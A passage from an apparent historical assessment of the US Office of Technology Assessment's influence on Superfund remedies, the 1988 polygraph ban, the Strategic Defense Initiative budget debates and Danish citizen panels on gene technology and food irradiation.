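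The Deseret News, a Utah newspaper, reported that in five of the ten cases EPA had chosen a treatment before it had results from small-scale trials at the site. EPA had signed eight of the ten decisions on 29 or 30 September 1987, the last two days of the budget year, and the other two on the last day of the next quarter. OTA suspected that officials had rushed the decisions to raise the number of sites moving through the programme. It also accused EPA of choosing some temporary remedies "purely because they are cheaper in the short run".

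OTA chose the ten cases because it thought they were representative, so they are weaker evidence than a random sample would be. The study is strong evidence that EPA had not fully adopted the preference, but it does not show that the law had no effect, because an agency can use treatment much more than before and still not choose it consistently. Some of EPA's caution about unproven methods agreed with OTA's 1985 advice, but OTA had not recommended spending millions on temporary remedies and calling the site clean.

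The Office of Technology Assessment's *Coming Clean* (1989) was milder in tone. Gibbons acknowledged that EPA had carried out hundreds of emergency responses and removed the main immediate threats at many sites, though most of the clean-up remained to be done. He saw "ample reason to be optimistic" and offered possible reforms. But the argument continued, and in October 1995 the Congressional Research Service (1995) listed the choice of remedies and clean-up standards as one of two main areas of dispute over renewing Superfund.

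The hazardous waste reports reach outcome level 2, but the evidence is weaker than in the energy case, where ERDA acknowledged OTA's influence in print. Here the direct claim of influence comes from OTA itself. Congress would almost certainly have tightened both laws without OTA, but OTA probably helped shape their terms, especially on small producers and less certainly on permanent treatment. The case does not reach level 3. EPA had begun to use more treatment before the 1986 law, partly because of its own policy and a shortage of acceptable landfills, and GAO's count ends a year before the preference took effect. The hammers of 1984 are more likely to have changed what companies did with their waste, but crediting OTA with that change would require disposal records from after the deadlines and stronger proof that OTA shaped those clauses.

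## Lie detectors in American workplaces, 1983–1990

OTA reviewed the evidence for lie detectors in 1983. The *Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988* then banned most private employers from using them on job applicants and staff. This was more direct than the Superfund law, whose effects are hard to trace because it left EPA free to choose between methods. According to *Science and Congress*, a history of OTA in the magazine The New Atlantis, Congress passed the polygraph Act "in no small part" because of OTA's findings.

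### How the test works

While a person answers questions, a polygraph measures breathing with tubes around the chest and abdomen, blood pressure with a cuff on the upper arm, and sweating with electrodes on the fingers. Lying can change all three, but so can fear, anger or embarrassment. No known bodily response is unique to lying, so the examiner has to infer deception from which questions produce the strongest reactions.

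In criminal investigations, examiners mostly use control questions. They might ask a suspect whether he stole $750 from an office, and whether he ever stole anything from an employer before he was 25. In a long interview beforehand, the examiner makes sure the suspect will answer no to the second question but feel uneasy about it. An innocent person should then react more to this vague control question, and a thief more to the one about the $750. If the two reactions are similar, the result is inconclusive.

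Job applicants usually got a cruder test. There was no particular crime to ask about, so the examiner compared their reactions to neutral questions with their reactions to questions about matters such as theft. An honest but nervous applicant could easily fail.

The validity of a polygraph test is how accurately it separates liars from people telling the truth. Agreement between examiners does not prove validity, because two examiners can make the same mistake. Usefulness does not prove it either, since a suspect who believes in the machine may confess even if its readings mean nothing. To measure validity, researchers need to know who lied. In real cases they have to rely on confessions, verdicts or lawyers' opinions, all of which can be wrong. In a laboratory they can stage the crime, but their subjects are mostly students with much less to lose than a real suspect.

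### OTA's review

Jack Brooks, who had insisted in 1972 that members of Congress should fill the board of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), chaired the House Committee on Government Operations by 1983. The Defense Department wanted to test more of its staff, and on 3 February Brooks asked OTA whether the science supported polygraph testing. Frank Horton, the committee's senior Republican, backed the request. They asked only about validity, so OTA did not consider privacy, ethics or usefulness. OTA ran no experiments for *Scientific Validity of Polygraph Testing* (1983), which reviews existing research.

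OTA found 24 studies of the control question method that met minimum scientific standards, 10 of real criminal cases and 14 of laboratory tests. Their results are in the review's last chapter, *Conclusions*.

| Result | Real cases: average (range) | Laboratory: average (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty people identified | 86.3% (70.6–98.6%) | 63.7% (35.4–100%) |
| Guilty people cleared | 10.2% (0–29.4%) | 10.4% (0–28.7%) |
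| Innocent people cleared | 76.0% (12.5–94.1%) | 57.9% (32–91%) |
| Innocent people accused | 19.1% (0–75%) | 14.1% (2–50.7%) |

The remaining results, about a quarter of the total in the laboratory, were inconclusive. Results varied so widely across studies that OTA refused to give a single figure for accuracy. It concluded that in criminal investigations the polygraph detected lies better than chance, but with error rates that "could be considered significant".

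There was hardly any research on using lie detectors to screen employees. OTA found four relevant studies, all with serious flaws, and none had tested the uses that the government was proposing. One showed only that examiners agreed with each other. Another used students and asked them nothing about national security. The CIA claimed to have classified research that supported its testing, but OTA did not review it. OTA concluded that the available evidence did not establish that screening was valid.

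That is weaker than showing that screening fails. But OTA also had a mathematical reason to expect trouble.

### Why screening accuses the innocent

Suppose an employer tests 1,000 people, 50 of whom are thieves, and the test is right 95 percent of the time about both thieves and honest people. On average, it correctly flags 95 percent of the 50 thieves, or 47.5 people, and wrongly flags 5 percent of the 950 honest people, which is also 47.5. Half of the people it flags are therefore innocent, even though the assumed accuracy is far higher than most of the research suggested.

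The result depends heavily on how many of the people tested are guilty. The first row below is an added comparison, and the others follow OTA's examples.

| Guilty people per 1,000 tested | Accuracy | Guilty people accused | Innocent people accused | Innocent share of the accused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 95% | 475 | 25 | 5% |
| 50 | 95% | 47.5 | 47.5 | 50% |
| 50 | 90% | 45 | 95 | 68% |
| 1 | 95% | about 1 | about 50 | 98% |
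| 1 | 99% | about 1 | about 10 | 91% |

The police usually test people only after narrowing down the suspects, so they are closer to the first row. An agency looking for one spy among 1,000 employees is in the last two rows. If 50 of 1,000 people tested were guilty, about 43 guilty people and 181 innocent ones would fail the test at the average error rates from real cases.

OTA acknowledged that nobody had checked these calculations against real screening programmes. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, replied that it had seen very few false accusations and never made a decision based on the test alone. It also told OTA that it cared most about what people admitted in interviews before and after the test. This is a reasonable defence of the polygraph as an aid to interrogation, but it does not make the readings more accurate.

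### From government leaks to job applicants

On 11 March 1983, five weeks after Brooks's request, President Reagan issued a directive against leaks. Agencies could require employees to take a polygraph test when classified information got out and penalise those who refused. The Defense Department planned to go further by testing, at irregular intervals, people with access to certain secrets. On 19 October, the Justice Department announced that agencies throughout the government could use polygraphs to screen employees with such access. OTA presented its findings the same day at a hearing before Brooks's subcommittee.

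Congress had already intervened in July, when Brooks obtained an amendment that stopped the Defense Department from changing its rules before 15 April 1984. OTA had not yet reported, so its findings cannot explain the delay. The committee later used them in its own report, *The Administration's Initiatives to Expand Polygraph Use and Impose Lifelong Censorship* (1983), which called for the administration to drop the new testing. But the committee had found the scientific support for polygraphs inadequate in 1965 and again in 1976, so OTA gave it better evidence for a position it already held.

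Private employers' use of lie detectors was a separate dispute, and members of Congress introduced almost 50 bills on it from the early 1970s to 1988. The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Testing* (1987) cites a newspaper estimate that testing had grown to about two million private-sector applicants and employees a year. According to Time's *Honestly, Can We Trust You?*, a New York department store fired Shama Holleman, a student working as a cashier, over a test result after a month of good work.

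In the Congress of 1985–86, the House passed a ban on polygraph testing by private employers that exempted five industries. Senators Orrin Hatch and Edward Kennedy proposed a ban with no industry exemptions, but the session ended before the Senate voted on it. At a hearing, even F. Lee Bailey, a well-known advocate of the polygraph, said that the 15-minute examinations common in workplaces were not real tests.

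Unions supported a ban. The AFL-CIO, the main union federation, sent a witness to the Senate's hearing in June 1987, and the head of the food and retail workers' union said 90 percent of its contracts already prohibited the tests. The Teamsters' national freight contract, however, allowed employers to test applicants, but not existing staff. The American Medical Association testified that the polygraph was only somewhat better than chance. Employers argued that the threat of a test deterred theft and that innocent workers could use one to clear their names. The Reagan administration sided with the employers. Assistant Attorney General Markman (1987) told a House subcommittee that the Justice Department "vigorously" opposed the bill.

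In November 1987 the House passed another ban by 254 votes to 158, this time exempting two industries. Kennedy and Hatch then proposed a new bill that banned tests of applicants and random tests of staff, but allowed an employer who had suffered a specific loss to ask for a test. The employee had to have had access to the missing property, the employer needed a reasonable suspicion, and nobody could lose a job over the result without further evidence. Associations of bankers, restaurants and retailers that had opposed the House bill endorsed this one.

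The bill separated the uses with some scientific support from those with none, as OTA had done. The Senate Committee on Labor and Human Resources quoted OTA's conclusion on screening in its report on the bill, *Polygraph Protection Act of 1987* (1988). The committee also warned that a test with 95 percent accuracy would label 47 innocent people in every 1,000 as guilty. This is the figure from OTA's example, rounded down, but the committee did not credit OTA or mention that the example assumes 50 of the 1,000 people are guilty.

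The written evidence of influence is therefore much better than for the waste laws, where the main claim came from OTA itself. Other explanations are still possible. The compromise had the political advantage of winning over employers, and the committee had the medical association's testimony as well as OTA's report. The American Polygraph Association (1988), which represents examiners, attributed the Act to more than 25 years of bills, hearings and argument.

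The Senate passed its bill on 3 March 1988 by 69 votes to 27. The House vote had fallen short of the two thirds needed to override a veto, although the CIA's internal memo *Senate Passage of Polygraph Legislation* (1988) called both chambers' majorities veto-proof. Reagan still signed the Act on 27 June.

### Who was exempt

*Legal Trends and the Lie Detector* (1988), an article for lawyers, explained that the final Act did not apply to federal, state or local governments as employers. The Act also let private security firms and drug companies continue some testing. Congress had therefore used OTA's review, which was about federal testing, to restrict testing by private employers but not by the federal government.

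The Senate committee argued that the Constitution already protected government workers, and that agencies tested their contractors' staff under strict rules and never relied on the result alone. Senator Dan Quayle, who voted against the bill in committee, asked why the same device should be unreliable for drug wholesalers but reliable for defence contractors. His objection had scientific merit, because spies are probably rarer than dishonest shop assistants, so a larger share of the accusations should be false when testing for spies. OTA had also warned that the people the government most wanted to catch might be the best trained to beat the test.

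Federal agencies carried out about 23,000 polygraph examinations in 1982, more than three times as many as in 1973, and the NSA accounted for almost half of them. The Act allowed agencies to continue. The Department of Energy did not stop using polygraphs to screen applicants and staff without a specific cause until October 2006, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2007). By then the National Academy of Sciences had also questioned the tests' accuracy.

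### Written honesty tests

Cross (1989) wrote in *Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988* that the Act eliminated 85 percent of tests. This looks like an estimate of the tests the Act prohibited, not a count of the tests employers stopped giving. The Senate committee had estimated that 70 percent of tests were for job applicants and another 15 percent were random tests of staff, which also total 85 percent. Still, the Senate's version of the ban carried civil penalties of up to $10,000, and employers were soon looking for alternatives.

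Employers turned to questionnaires. Some had direct questions about honesty, such as whether taking small items home from work is stealing. Others had questions whose purpose was hidden, such as how often the applicant blushed. Such tests had existed since the 1920s, but the ban increased their use. By 1990 about 6,000 organisations were giving up to 5 million a year, according to an estimate cited by FindLaw, a legal website. The Senate committee had left written tests out of its bill because it had heard few complaints about them. Quayle had also asked about them.

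The House Committee on Education and Labor asked the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to examine integrity tests. For *The Use of Integrity Tests for Pre-Employment Screening* (1990), OTA reviewed studies in which employers hired everyone regardless of score and then tracked who was caught stealing. Between 73 and 97 percent of the people who failed the test were never caught. Some of them may have stolen undetected, since employers detected theft by only 2 to 10 percent of those they hired. But such low numbers create the same problem as with the polygraph, because when few people are known to be guilty, most of those who fail will appear innocent.

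Test publishers had done most of the research on written honesty tests. OTA concluded that this research was insufficient to show that the tests could reliably predict dishonesty, but did not claim that they could not. *Integrity Testing* (Jones, Arnold and Harris, 1991), published in a security trade journal, attacked OTA's report as scientifically flawed and likely to mislead employers and state legislatures. A House subcommittee held a hearing on the report in September 1990. Massachusetts and Rhode Island restricted written tests under their polygraph laws, but FindLaw reported no federal regulation of them.

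Moving employers from lie detectors to written tests still counts as steering, but it is less clear whether the change helped applicants. They no longer had to be interrogated while attached to a machine, but because written tests are cheap, employers may have ended up judging more people by a method of unproven validity. The Act was not the only cause of the growth in written testing, since employers also wanted protection against lawsuits over hiring dangerous or incompetent staff.

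Congress would probably have restricted private polygraph testing eventually without OTA, because the House had already voted to do so and the unions wanted it. The Act mostly banned screening but let employers use tests to investigate a specific loss. OTA's contribution is clearest in that distinction, which probably made the bill easier to pass. The case reaches outcome level 3, with OTA as one of several causes, although nobody seems to have measured how far private testing fell.

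## The Strategic Defense Initiative, 1984–1988

In its next major dispute with the Reagan administration, OTA had to judge weapons that nobody had built, whereas the lie detector was already in wide use when OTA reviewed it.

On 23 March 1983 President Reagan asked American scientists to find a way to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". This led to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on shooting down Soviet missiles, which critics called Star Wars. Lakoff and York (1989) write in *A Shield in Space?* that Reagan decided on it without consulting his cabinet or the Defense and State departments. The book is openly hostile to SDI, but York knew how such decisions were usually made because he had once directed the Pentagon's research.

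OTA published three studies of missile defence between 1984 and 1988, all of them discouraging. Over the same years Congress regularly gave SDI less money than Reagan requested. The studies may have influenced Congress, but the timing alone doesn't show that they did.

### Carter's paper on beam weapons

The best time to attack a long-range missile is in the first several minutes of its flight, before it releases its warheads. A single hit then destroys many warheads and decoys, as Hildreth (1988) explained in *The Strategic Defense Initiative*, a briefing for Congress. Lasers and particle beams looked promising for this because they deliver their energy at or near the speed of light.

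OTA expected Congress to ask about beam weapons, so it hired Ashton Carter, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had once worked for OTA. Carter had a high security clearance and spent three days at the Livermore weapons laboratory, where scientists briefed him on an X-ray laser. He asked whether beam weapons could work and how the Soviet Union could counter them, for example by building missiles that finished their climb faster. He concluded that the prospect of a defence saving the country from mortal damage was "so remote" that it should not be the basis of "public expectation or national policy".

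Senator Larry Pressler, who had asked OTA to publish the findings before a hearing, released the paper on 24 April 1984. The next day Gibbons, still OTA's director, read large sections of it to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee.

### The Pentagon's demand

On 4 June William Taft, the deputy secretary of defense, asked OTA to withdraw the paper. The Pentagon complained of "numerous errors" and "false conclusions". Gibbons sent the paper and the Pentagon's criticisms to three reviewers: the physicist Charles Townes, the retired general Glenn Kent and William Perry, a former undersecretary of defense. They praised Carter's work and advised against withdrawing it, and OTA let it stand.

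Warner (1984) presented the critics' case in *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment*, written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that supported SDI. A full OTA assessment had an advisory panel, dozens of outside reviewers and the approval of OTA's congressional board. Carter's paper had no panel and no board approval, because OTA classed it as a background paper. It cost $29,700, $300 less than the director could spend without asking the board. Carter also had links to the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that campaigned against SDI. He and his OTA manager got only informal advice on whether the text contained secrets. Several groups of experts, including SDI's own study team, disputed his technical claims. Warner called all three of Gibbons's reviewers unsympathetic to missile defence, but gave evidence of this only for Townes.

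The complaint about procedure was fair. OTA's rules allowed it to publish the paper but were poorly suited to a verdict on the president's best-known defence programme. Politicians and commentators then cited the paper as OTA's official view, and Gibbons had encouraged this by reading it to the Senate. According to Warner, OTA's council of outside advisers told Gibbons it was dissatisfied with the study.

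Peter Blair, a former assistant director of OTA who worked there at the time, defended the paper in Statecraft's *How to Assess the Future's Technologies*. He said the dispute was technical, not partisan, and that Carter had answered the narrow question of whether SDI would work. Blair thought the evidence was already clear that it would not work "as envisioned initially". Later events support him, since by the end of 1986 the administration was planning a first system that used rockets instead of beams and would only disrupt a Soviet attack. But even if Carter was right about the weapons, OTA may have been careless in how it published his findings.

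### A broader assessment in 1985

The House Armed Services Committee and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee asked the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) for a full study, which became *Ballistic Missile Defense Technologies* (1985). OTA appointed a panel of 21 for the study. Its members included both Carter and Frederick Seitz, who had signed a letter attacking Carter's paper, as well as executives from defence contractors and a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

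OTA divided the technical problem in two. Engineers would first have to turn individual devices, such as sensors and lasers, into working weapons. Those weapons would then have to work against an enemy trying to defeat them, which is much harder to predict. OTA also considered whether working defences would be desirable, looking at their effects on crises, the arms race, diplomacy and the budget.

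This time OTA wanted to "illuminate, rather than adjudicate" the debate, and admitted that it had more questions than answers. But it pointed out that protecting the population against a determined Soviet attack did not appear to be a goal of the programme, although many people had taken Reagan's speech to mean that it was. According to The New Atlantis, the study was more balanced than Carter's paper but still gave supporters of missile defence little hope.

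### Software that nobody could test

Congress ordered a third study in the law that funded SDI for the 1986 budget year, and in the accompanying conference report it told OTA to examine whether the necessary software was feasible. The advisory panel included David Parnas, a computer scientist, and O'Dean Judd, who became SDI's chief scientist. OTA held a workshop on software in January 1987.

By then SDI's managers had a three-phase plan. In the first phase, space-based rockets would hit missiles as they climbed, and ground-based rockets would hit warheads before they re-entered the atmosphere. The Office of Technology Assessment judged in *SDI* (1988) that, on optimistic assumptions, this system might be ready between 1995 and 2000. It might then stop anywhere from a few attacking warheads to "a modest fraction" of them. The Soviet Union could probably adapt existing missiles to attack the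 satellites.

All three phases needed software to run the battle. It would have to detect launches, track thousands of objects, tell warheads from decoys, assign weapons to targets and check which targets had survived. People could not do this in the few minutes available, so the whole defence would depend on the software working correctly.

Any large new program contains mistakes, and programmers find and correct many of them by using it in the conditions it was written for. For a missile defence those conditions are a full-scale nuclear attack, which nobody can stage. Engineers can test a sensor, fire a rocket at a single target or feed a simulated attack into the computers. But the people who write a simulation have to guess how the enemy's missiles and decoys will behave. If the programmers made the same wrong guess, the simulation won't reveal that the software would fail in a real attack.

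The Soviet Union would have good reason to act in ways the designers had not expected. Whenever it changed its missiles, programmers would have to change the software, which often introduces new mistakes. The first complete test would therefore be a war, when there would be no time to fix them.

Software errors can also make additional layers of defence ineffective. Suppose that a defence has three layers, and each misses a fifth of the warheads that reach it. If the layers fail independently, 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent, of the warheads get through, which is 80 out of 10,000. But if all three use the same tracking software, and an error causes it to classify half the warheads as decoys, at least 5,000 get through, and a fourth layer using that software would not stop them.

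OTA called dependable software "a formidable challenge" because it would be hard to test realistically. It warned of a serious risk that the system would "suffer a catastrophic failure" the first time it was used in a war. The Los Angeles Times repeated that phrase in *Panel Says ‘Star Wars’ Wouldn’t Work* in April 1988, and also noted OTA's view that much of SDI's research was in the national interest.

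The argument is strongest against Reagan's original hope of replacing nuclear deterrence, because a country could hardly give up deterrence for a shield whose reliability nobody could measure. It matters less if the aim is only to make an attacker unsure of success, which is how the administration justified the first phase, and it does not prove that the software would fail.

OTA gave Congress a classified version of its report at the end of August 1987, then spent months arguing with the Defense Department over what it could publish. The public version appeared in May 1988 without its last three chapters, which dealt with ways to defeat a missile defence. OTA complained in the preface that the department's position "stifles rational public debate".

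### Requests and appropriations

The table below covers the Pentagon's share of SDI, which was about nine tenths of the total. Most figures up to 1988 come from Hale's (1987) testimony for the Congressional Budget Office and an earlier briefing, Hildreth's *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (1987). The 1986 request is from the Los Angeles Times' *Program's Foes Seek to Cut 1986 Appropriation*, and the 1990 request is from the Heritage Foundation's *Congress's SDI Cuts Deserve a Bush Veto*.

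According to the General Accounting Office's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1993), Congress gave SDI 21 percent less than requested in 1985 and 20 to 36 percent less in every year up to 1993. The estimates in the table apply those limits, except for 1989.

| Budget year | Requested ($ billion) | Provided ($ billion) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | No separate SDI request | 1.0 | – |
| 1985 | About 1.8 (estimate) | 1.4 | 21% |
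| 1986 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 27% |
| 1987 | 4.2–5.2 (estimate) | 3.3 | 20–36% |
| 1988 | 5.2 | 3.3–4.2 (estimate) | 20–36% |
| 1989 | 6.3 (planned in early 1987, later lowered) | About 3.4 (yearly average, 1988–1991) | 20–36% |
| 1990 | 4.6 | 2.9–3.7 (estimate) | 20–36% |

The average for 1988–1991 follows from the General Accounting Office's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1991), which put SDI's total funding up to 1991 at $20.9 billion.

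Congress first cut Reagan's request for SDI a few months after Carter's paper came out, so the paper could have influenced the cut. But SDI's funding still grew after inflation, by 36 percent in 1985 and 85 percent in 1986. Congress would hardly have increased it so much if Carter had persuaded them that the goal was hopeless. The size of the cuts also depended on how much the administration requested, and GAO repeatedly criticised those requests as unrealistic.

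Rapid budget growth ended after 1987. Congress settled the 1988 budget before OTA published its third study, although members already had access to the classified version. If the software argument had changed many votes, the cuts should have been clearly deeper from 1989 on, but they stayed within their usual range. For 1992 Congress gave missile defence its highest funding yet and set a target date for deployment for the first time, according to the Congressional Budget Office (1992).

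Spending on beam weapons fits OTA's advice better. It peaked at $827 million in 1988 and fell to $162 million by 1993, according to a second audit, the General Accounting Office's *Ballistic Missile Defense*. Nearly half of the 1987 shortfall had also come out of beam-weapon funding. But Hildreth notes that Congress left SDI's managers to divide the money among technologies. The managers wanted something ready for a decision in the early 1990s, and rockets were closer to ready than lasers. Carter's doubts may have made it easier to favor rockets, but the budget records do not show a link.

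### Other reasons for restraint

The New Atlantis says that the 1988 report gave Democrats in Congress "ammunition to scale back the program". That is plausible, but the Democrats had several other arguments.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 was probably the most important constraint on SDI. It allowed the United States and the Soviet Union only a small ground-based defence each, and it banned the testing and deployment of defences in space. The Reagan administration proposed a new reading of the treaty that would permit more testing. Senator Sam Nunn led the opposition to this reading, and Congress required SDI to spend its 1988 money in line with the traditional one, which directly limited what the programme could test.

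Congress had also barred the deployment of any SDI system unless the president certified that it could survive an attack and that adding to it would cost less than Soviet countermeasures. These conditions closely resemble OTA's concerns, but Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to the administration, had announced both in February 1985, seven months before OTA's full assessment.

Other experts had similar doubts about the technology. A committee of the American Physical Society published a study of beam weapons in 1987, and Lakoff and York relied on it as well as on OTA's three reports. That same year, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, questioned whether the first phase could survive an attack and tell warheads from decoys. Officials later said they had redesigned the space-based rockets partly to answer such concerns from another Pentagon board. The Pentagon therefore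 had the main criticisms from its own advisers before OTA's third report was public.

Cost mattered every year. In 1985 opponents cited the federal deficit. By that spring SDI had spent only 2.5 percent of its money for the year, which helped their case. In June 1987 the Pentagon estimated the first phase alone at $145.7 billion. By November 1989 it had lowered the estimate to $55.3 billion, partly by redesigning the system and partly by changing how it estimated costs. The Los Angeles Times' *President Demands That Congress Keep 'Star Wars' Alive* reports that Reagan blamed "domestic budget pressures" for the threat of further cuts and said earlier cuts had set SDI back one to two years.

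The Cold War ended too late to explain the cuts of the mid-1980s, but its end explains much of what happened next. In January 1991 President George H. W. Bush dropped the aim of resisting a massive Soviet attack and redirected SDI towards defending against small or accidental attacks. Congress excluded space-based weapons from the first deployment. In 1993 the Clinton administration renamed the organisation, gave priority to defence against shorter-range missiles and announced the "end of the Star Wars era". By then SDI had cost $30.4 billion, including the Department of Energy's share.

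Research on ground-based rockets continued. President George W. Bush withdrew from the treaty in 2002, and by the autumn of 2004 the United States had placed a handful of interceptors in Alaska. By January 2008 there were more than 20 in Alaska and California, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (2008). They were meant to stop a few missiles from a country such as North Korea, so their deployment does not refute OTA's doubts about stopping thousands.

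The three studies reach outcome level 1. Senators, journalists and scholars used them, and the studies made it harder to present a near-perfect shield as a realistic goal. There is no good evidence that they changed a budget or a law. SDI grew fastest just after Carter's paper, and most of the later restraint can be explained by the treaty, the cost and the Pentagon's own advisers.

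## Danish citizen panels on gene technology and food irradiation, 1987–1989

The Danish Board of Technology offered politicians the considered opinion of panels of about fifteen people with no special knowledge of the subject. Two of its first panels have a reputation for changing policy. After a panel on gene technology met in 1987, Denmark's parliament, the Folketing, refused to fund genetic work on animals in a large research programme. After a panel on irradiated food met in 1989, parliament decided against irradiating any food except dry spices.

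A law of June 1985 created the Danish Board of Technology, which started work in 1986 during a public argument over computers and biotechnology. According to Heierbacher's *The Danish Board of Technology*, its two tasks were to encourage informed debate and to give independent advice on technology. The Board held more than 20 consensus conferences before the government ended its public status in 2011, according to Participedia, an online catalogue of citizen participation.

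### How a consensus conference works

The format came from American medicine. According to The Open University's *The consensus conference concept*, the National Institutes of Health began holding conferences in the late 1970s on questions about treatments that science alone could not settle. The Danish Board gave the panel seats to lay people.

According to Blok's *Experts on public trial* (2007), the Board chooses 14 to 16 citizens with a mix of backgrounds and appoints a planning committee of six to eight specialists, who must keep the programme balanced between disciplines. A writer, often a science journalist, prepares an introduction to the subject, and the committee approves it before the citizens read it.

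The panel then meets for two preparatory weekends to study the material, write the questions it wants answered and pick the experts it wants to hear. Andersen and Jæger (1999), in *Scenario workshops and consensus conferences*, emphasise that this lets the citizens set the agenda. They have less control over the answers, because they pick the experts from a list drawn up by the planning committee. When Britain copied the method for a conference on plant biotechnology, 16 people spent their two weekends reducing the subject to seven questions, Times Higher Education reported.

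The conference takes three or four days. The experts answer the questions in public, and the panel then writes its statement without outside influence. According to *The Danish Consensus Conference* (2026), its members talk until they reach a shared view rather than settling differences by majority vote or bargaining. The Board then distributes the statement to politicians and interested organisations. In 1989 the Board organised the irradiation conference together with the Folketing's research committee and held it in a hall of the parliament building.

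A panel of fifteen people is far too small to represent a country. Richard Sclove, an American campaigner for citizen involvement in science, replied that hearing fifteen was still better than the usual practice of hearing none. That is a good reason to listen to a panel, but not to treat its statement as public opinion.

The search for agreement can also hide disputes. Blok was more interested in the disagreements among experts that the conferences reveal. At a 2003 conference on environmental economics, the citizens made economists defend assumptions the economists normally took for granted. A politician in the audience might learn more from an exchange like that than from the final statement.

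Levidow (2022) points out that governments sponsored such events in response to actual or expected conflicts over technology. This makes the panels' influence harder to judge, because when a subject is already controversial, politicians will often act soon after a panel meets, whatever the panel writes.

### The biotechnology programme

The 1987 panel discussed gene technology in industry and agriculture while the Folketing was considering a biotechnology research programme. Three government-appointed experts had proposed a ten-year plan in January 1986, and the Social Democrats, then in opposition, put forward a similar one that spring. In November, the education minister, Bertel Haarder, proposed a smaller programme costing 500 million kroner over four years. The text of his proposal, Folketinget's *Forslag til folketingsbeslutning om iværksættelse af et bioteknologisk forsknings- og udviklingsprogram*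 (1986), lists livestock farming as one of eight research fields and sets no limit on genetic work on animals.

Every party that spoke in the first debate, on 4 December, supported a programme, and nobody brought up genetic work on animals. According to the record in Folketinget (1986), the Social Democrats found the proposal almost identical to their own. A member of the Liberal party, Venstre, hoped for crops that industry could turn into plastics. The Socialist People's Party wanted sceptical biologists to do some of the research. It also considered 5 million kroner a year too little for public information and technology assessment, and wanted the Board to control that money.

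On 7 May 1987, the research committee stated in Folketinget's *Betænkning over Forslag til folketingsbeslutning* (1987) that the programme could not support genetic manipulation of humans or higher animals. The programme could fund work on higher animals only at the level of cells. Members of seven parties signed the report, which also changed other parts of the programme.

| Subject | Proposal, November 1986 | Committee's version, May 1987 |
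|---|---|---|
| Main emphasis | Basic and applied research, linking public and private sectors | Primarily basic research |
| Genetic work on higher animals | No restriction | Cell-level experiments only |
| Information and technology assessment | 5 million kroner a year | 3 million in 1987, 6 million in 1988, more later |
| Control of that money | Not given to the Board | Given to the Board |
| Review | Report to the Folketing by the end of 1987 | Evaluation halfway through |

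The restriction on animal research was in the committee's remarks, not the resolution itself, but its supporters treated it as part of the programme. On 21 May the Folketing adopted the resolution by 103 votes to 6.

### What the panel contributed

Something had clearly changed between December and May, but the record of the final debate, Folketinget's *Forslag til folketingsbeslutning om iværksættelse af et bioteknologisk forsknings- og udviklingsprogram* (1987), contains little evidence that the panel caused the change. Only one speaker mentioned the conference, and she opposed the programme.

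Elisabeth Bruun Olesen of the Left Socialists said that the Board had "just" held the citizen panel on gene technology. The participants had disagreed about the technology, she said, but shared doubt and uncertainty. They had found many unanswered questions and much confusion among researchers and industry representatives. She wanted a public debate and money for critical research before the Folketing decided what else to support. Her party and the right-wing Progress Party cast the six votes against the programme.

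If Olesen described the panel fairly, its main message was that Denmark did not yet know enough. The majority went ahead anyway.

The dates also cast doubt on the claim that the panel caused the restriction. The committee had written the restriction by 7 May, two weeks before Olesen described the conference as recent. If the panel met after 7 May, it cannot have influenced the text, and if it met shortly before, it had very little time to do so.

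Supporters of the restriction explained it differently. Jytte Hilden, a Social Democrat, recalled countless meetings around the country where the thought of imaginary animals had terrified audiences. She said the change came about partly because members had had time to discuss the matter. Rahbæk Møller of the Socialist People's Party said nobody now needed to fear that the programme would create mythical beasts.

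The committee had also received a letter, dated 10 March, from the environmental group NOAH, which argued that commercial interest in livestock, among other fields, was already strong enough without money from the programme. NOAH objected, partly on ethical grounds, to a growth hormone that could raise a cow's milk yield by 40 percent. Danish television had meanwhile shown a man in what Olesen called a spacesuit spraying engineered microbes on American strawberry plants. Politicians had plenty of reasons to expect public unease without consulting a panel.

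Danish legislators had already set limits on gene technology in 1986, when they made it illegal to release genetically engineered organisms into the environment except in special cases, as The Scientist's *Danes Ban Genetic Release* reported. During the debate on that law, a member of the Christian People's Party welcomed its strict rules and said that researchers and industry had themselves asked for guidelines, according to Folketinget (1986).

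The restriction let the majority reassure worried voters and still spend almost all of the money as it wanted. The panel's influence on the larger budget for public debate is also uncertain, because the Socialist People's Party had already asked for that increase in December.

### What researchers and firms did next

The restriction applied only to this programme, whose original budget ran from 1987 to 1990, so it is no longer in force. Companies could still pay for research on animals. Danish institutions also took part in the European Community's separately funded biotechnology programme. A Community directive of 1990 set common rules for releasing engineered organisms, but Denmark could still decide what its own research programmes should support.

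Olesen had named Novo, Carlsberg and the Danish sugar factories among the firms that would benefit from the programme. Rahbæk Møller replied that it was mainly for universities. The government's report on the gene technology law, Folketinget's *Redegørelse om loven om miljø og genteknologi* (1988), shows that work continued beyond laboratory scale. By January 1988, officials had finished reviewing six large-scale trials, and three more were pending. They had also decided three cases on using gene technology in production, all of which went to appeal.

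By May 1989 the Folketing was also debating engineered plants. Folketinget's *Forhandling om redegørelse nr. R 22* (1989) records a debate about a trial release of engineered sugar beet. The 1987 restriction did not cover plants, so it cannot have held this work back.

It may have discouraged some academic research on whole animals. But neither the committee nor the speakers in the final debate named a project that would lose funding, and researchers could still apply for funding to work on cells. The question also stayed open, and in September 1992, 14 citizens discussed what the Board called technological animals at another of its conferences, according to Participedia.

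### Irradiated food

Irradiation exposes food to gamma rays, X-rays or an electron beam. This kills bacteria and insects and can make food keep longer, without making it radioactive at the energies used. An international conference concluded that irradiation could reduce food poisoning and losses after harvest. Eighteen countries recorded their own endorsements or reservations, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's journal, the IAEA Bulletin (1989).

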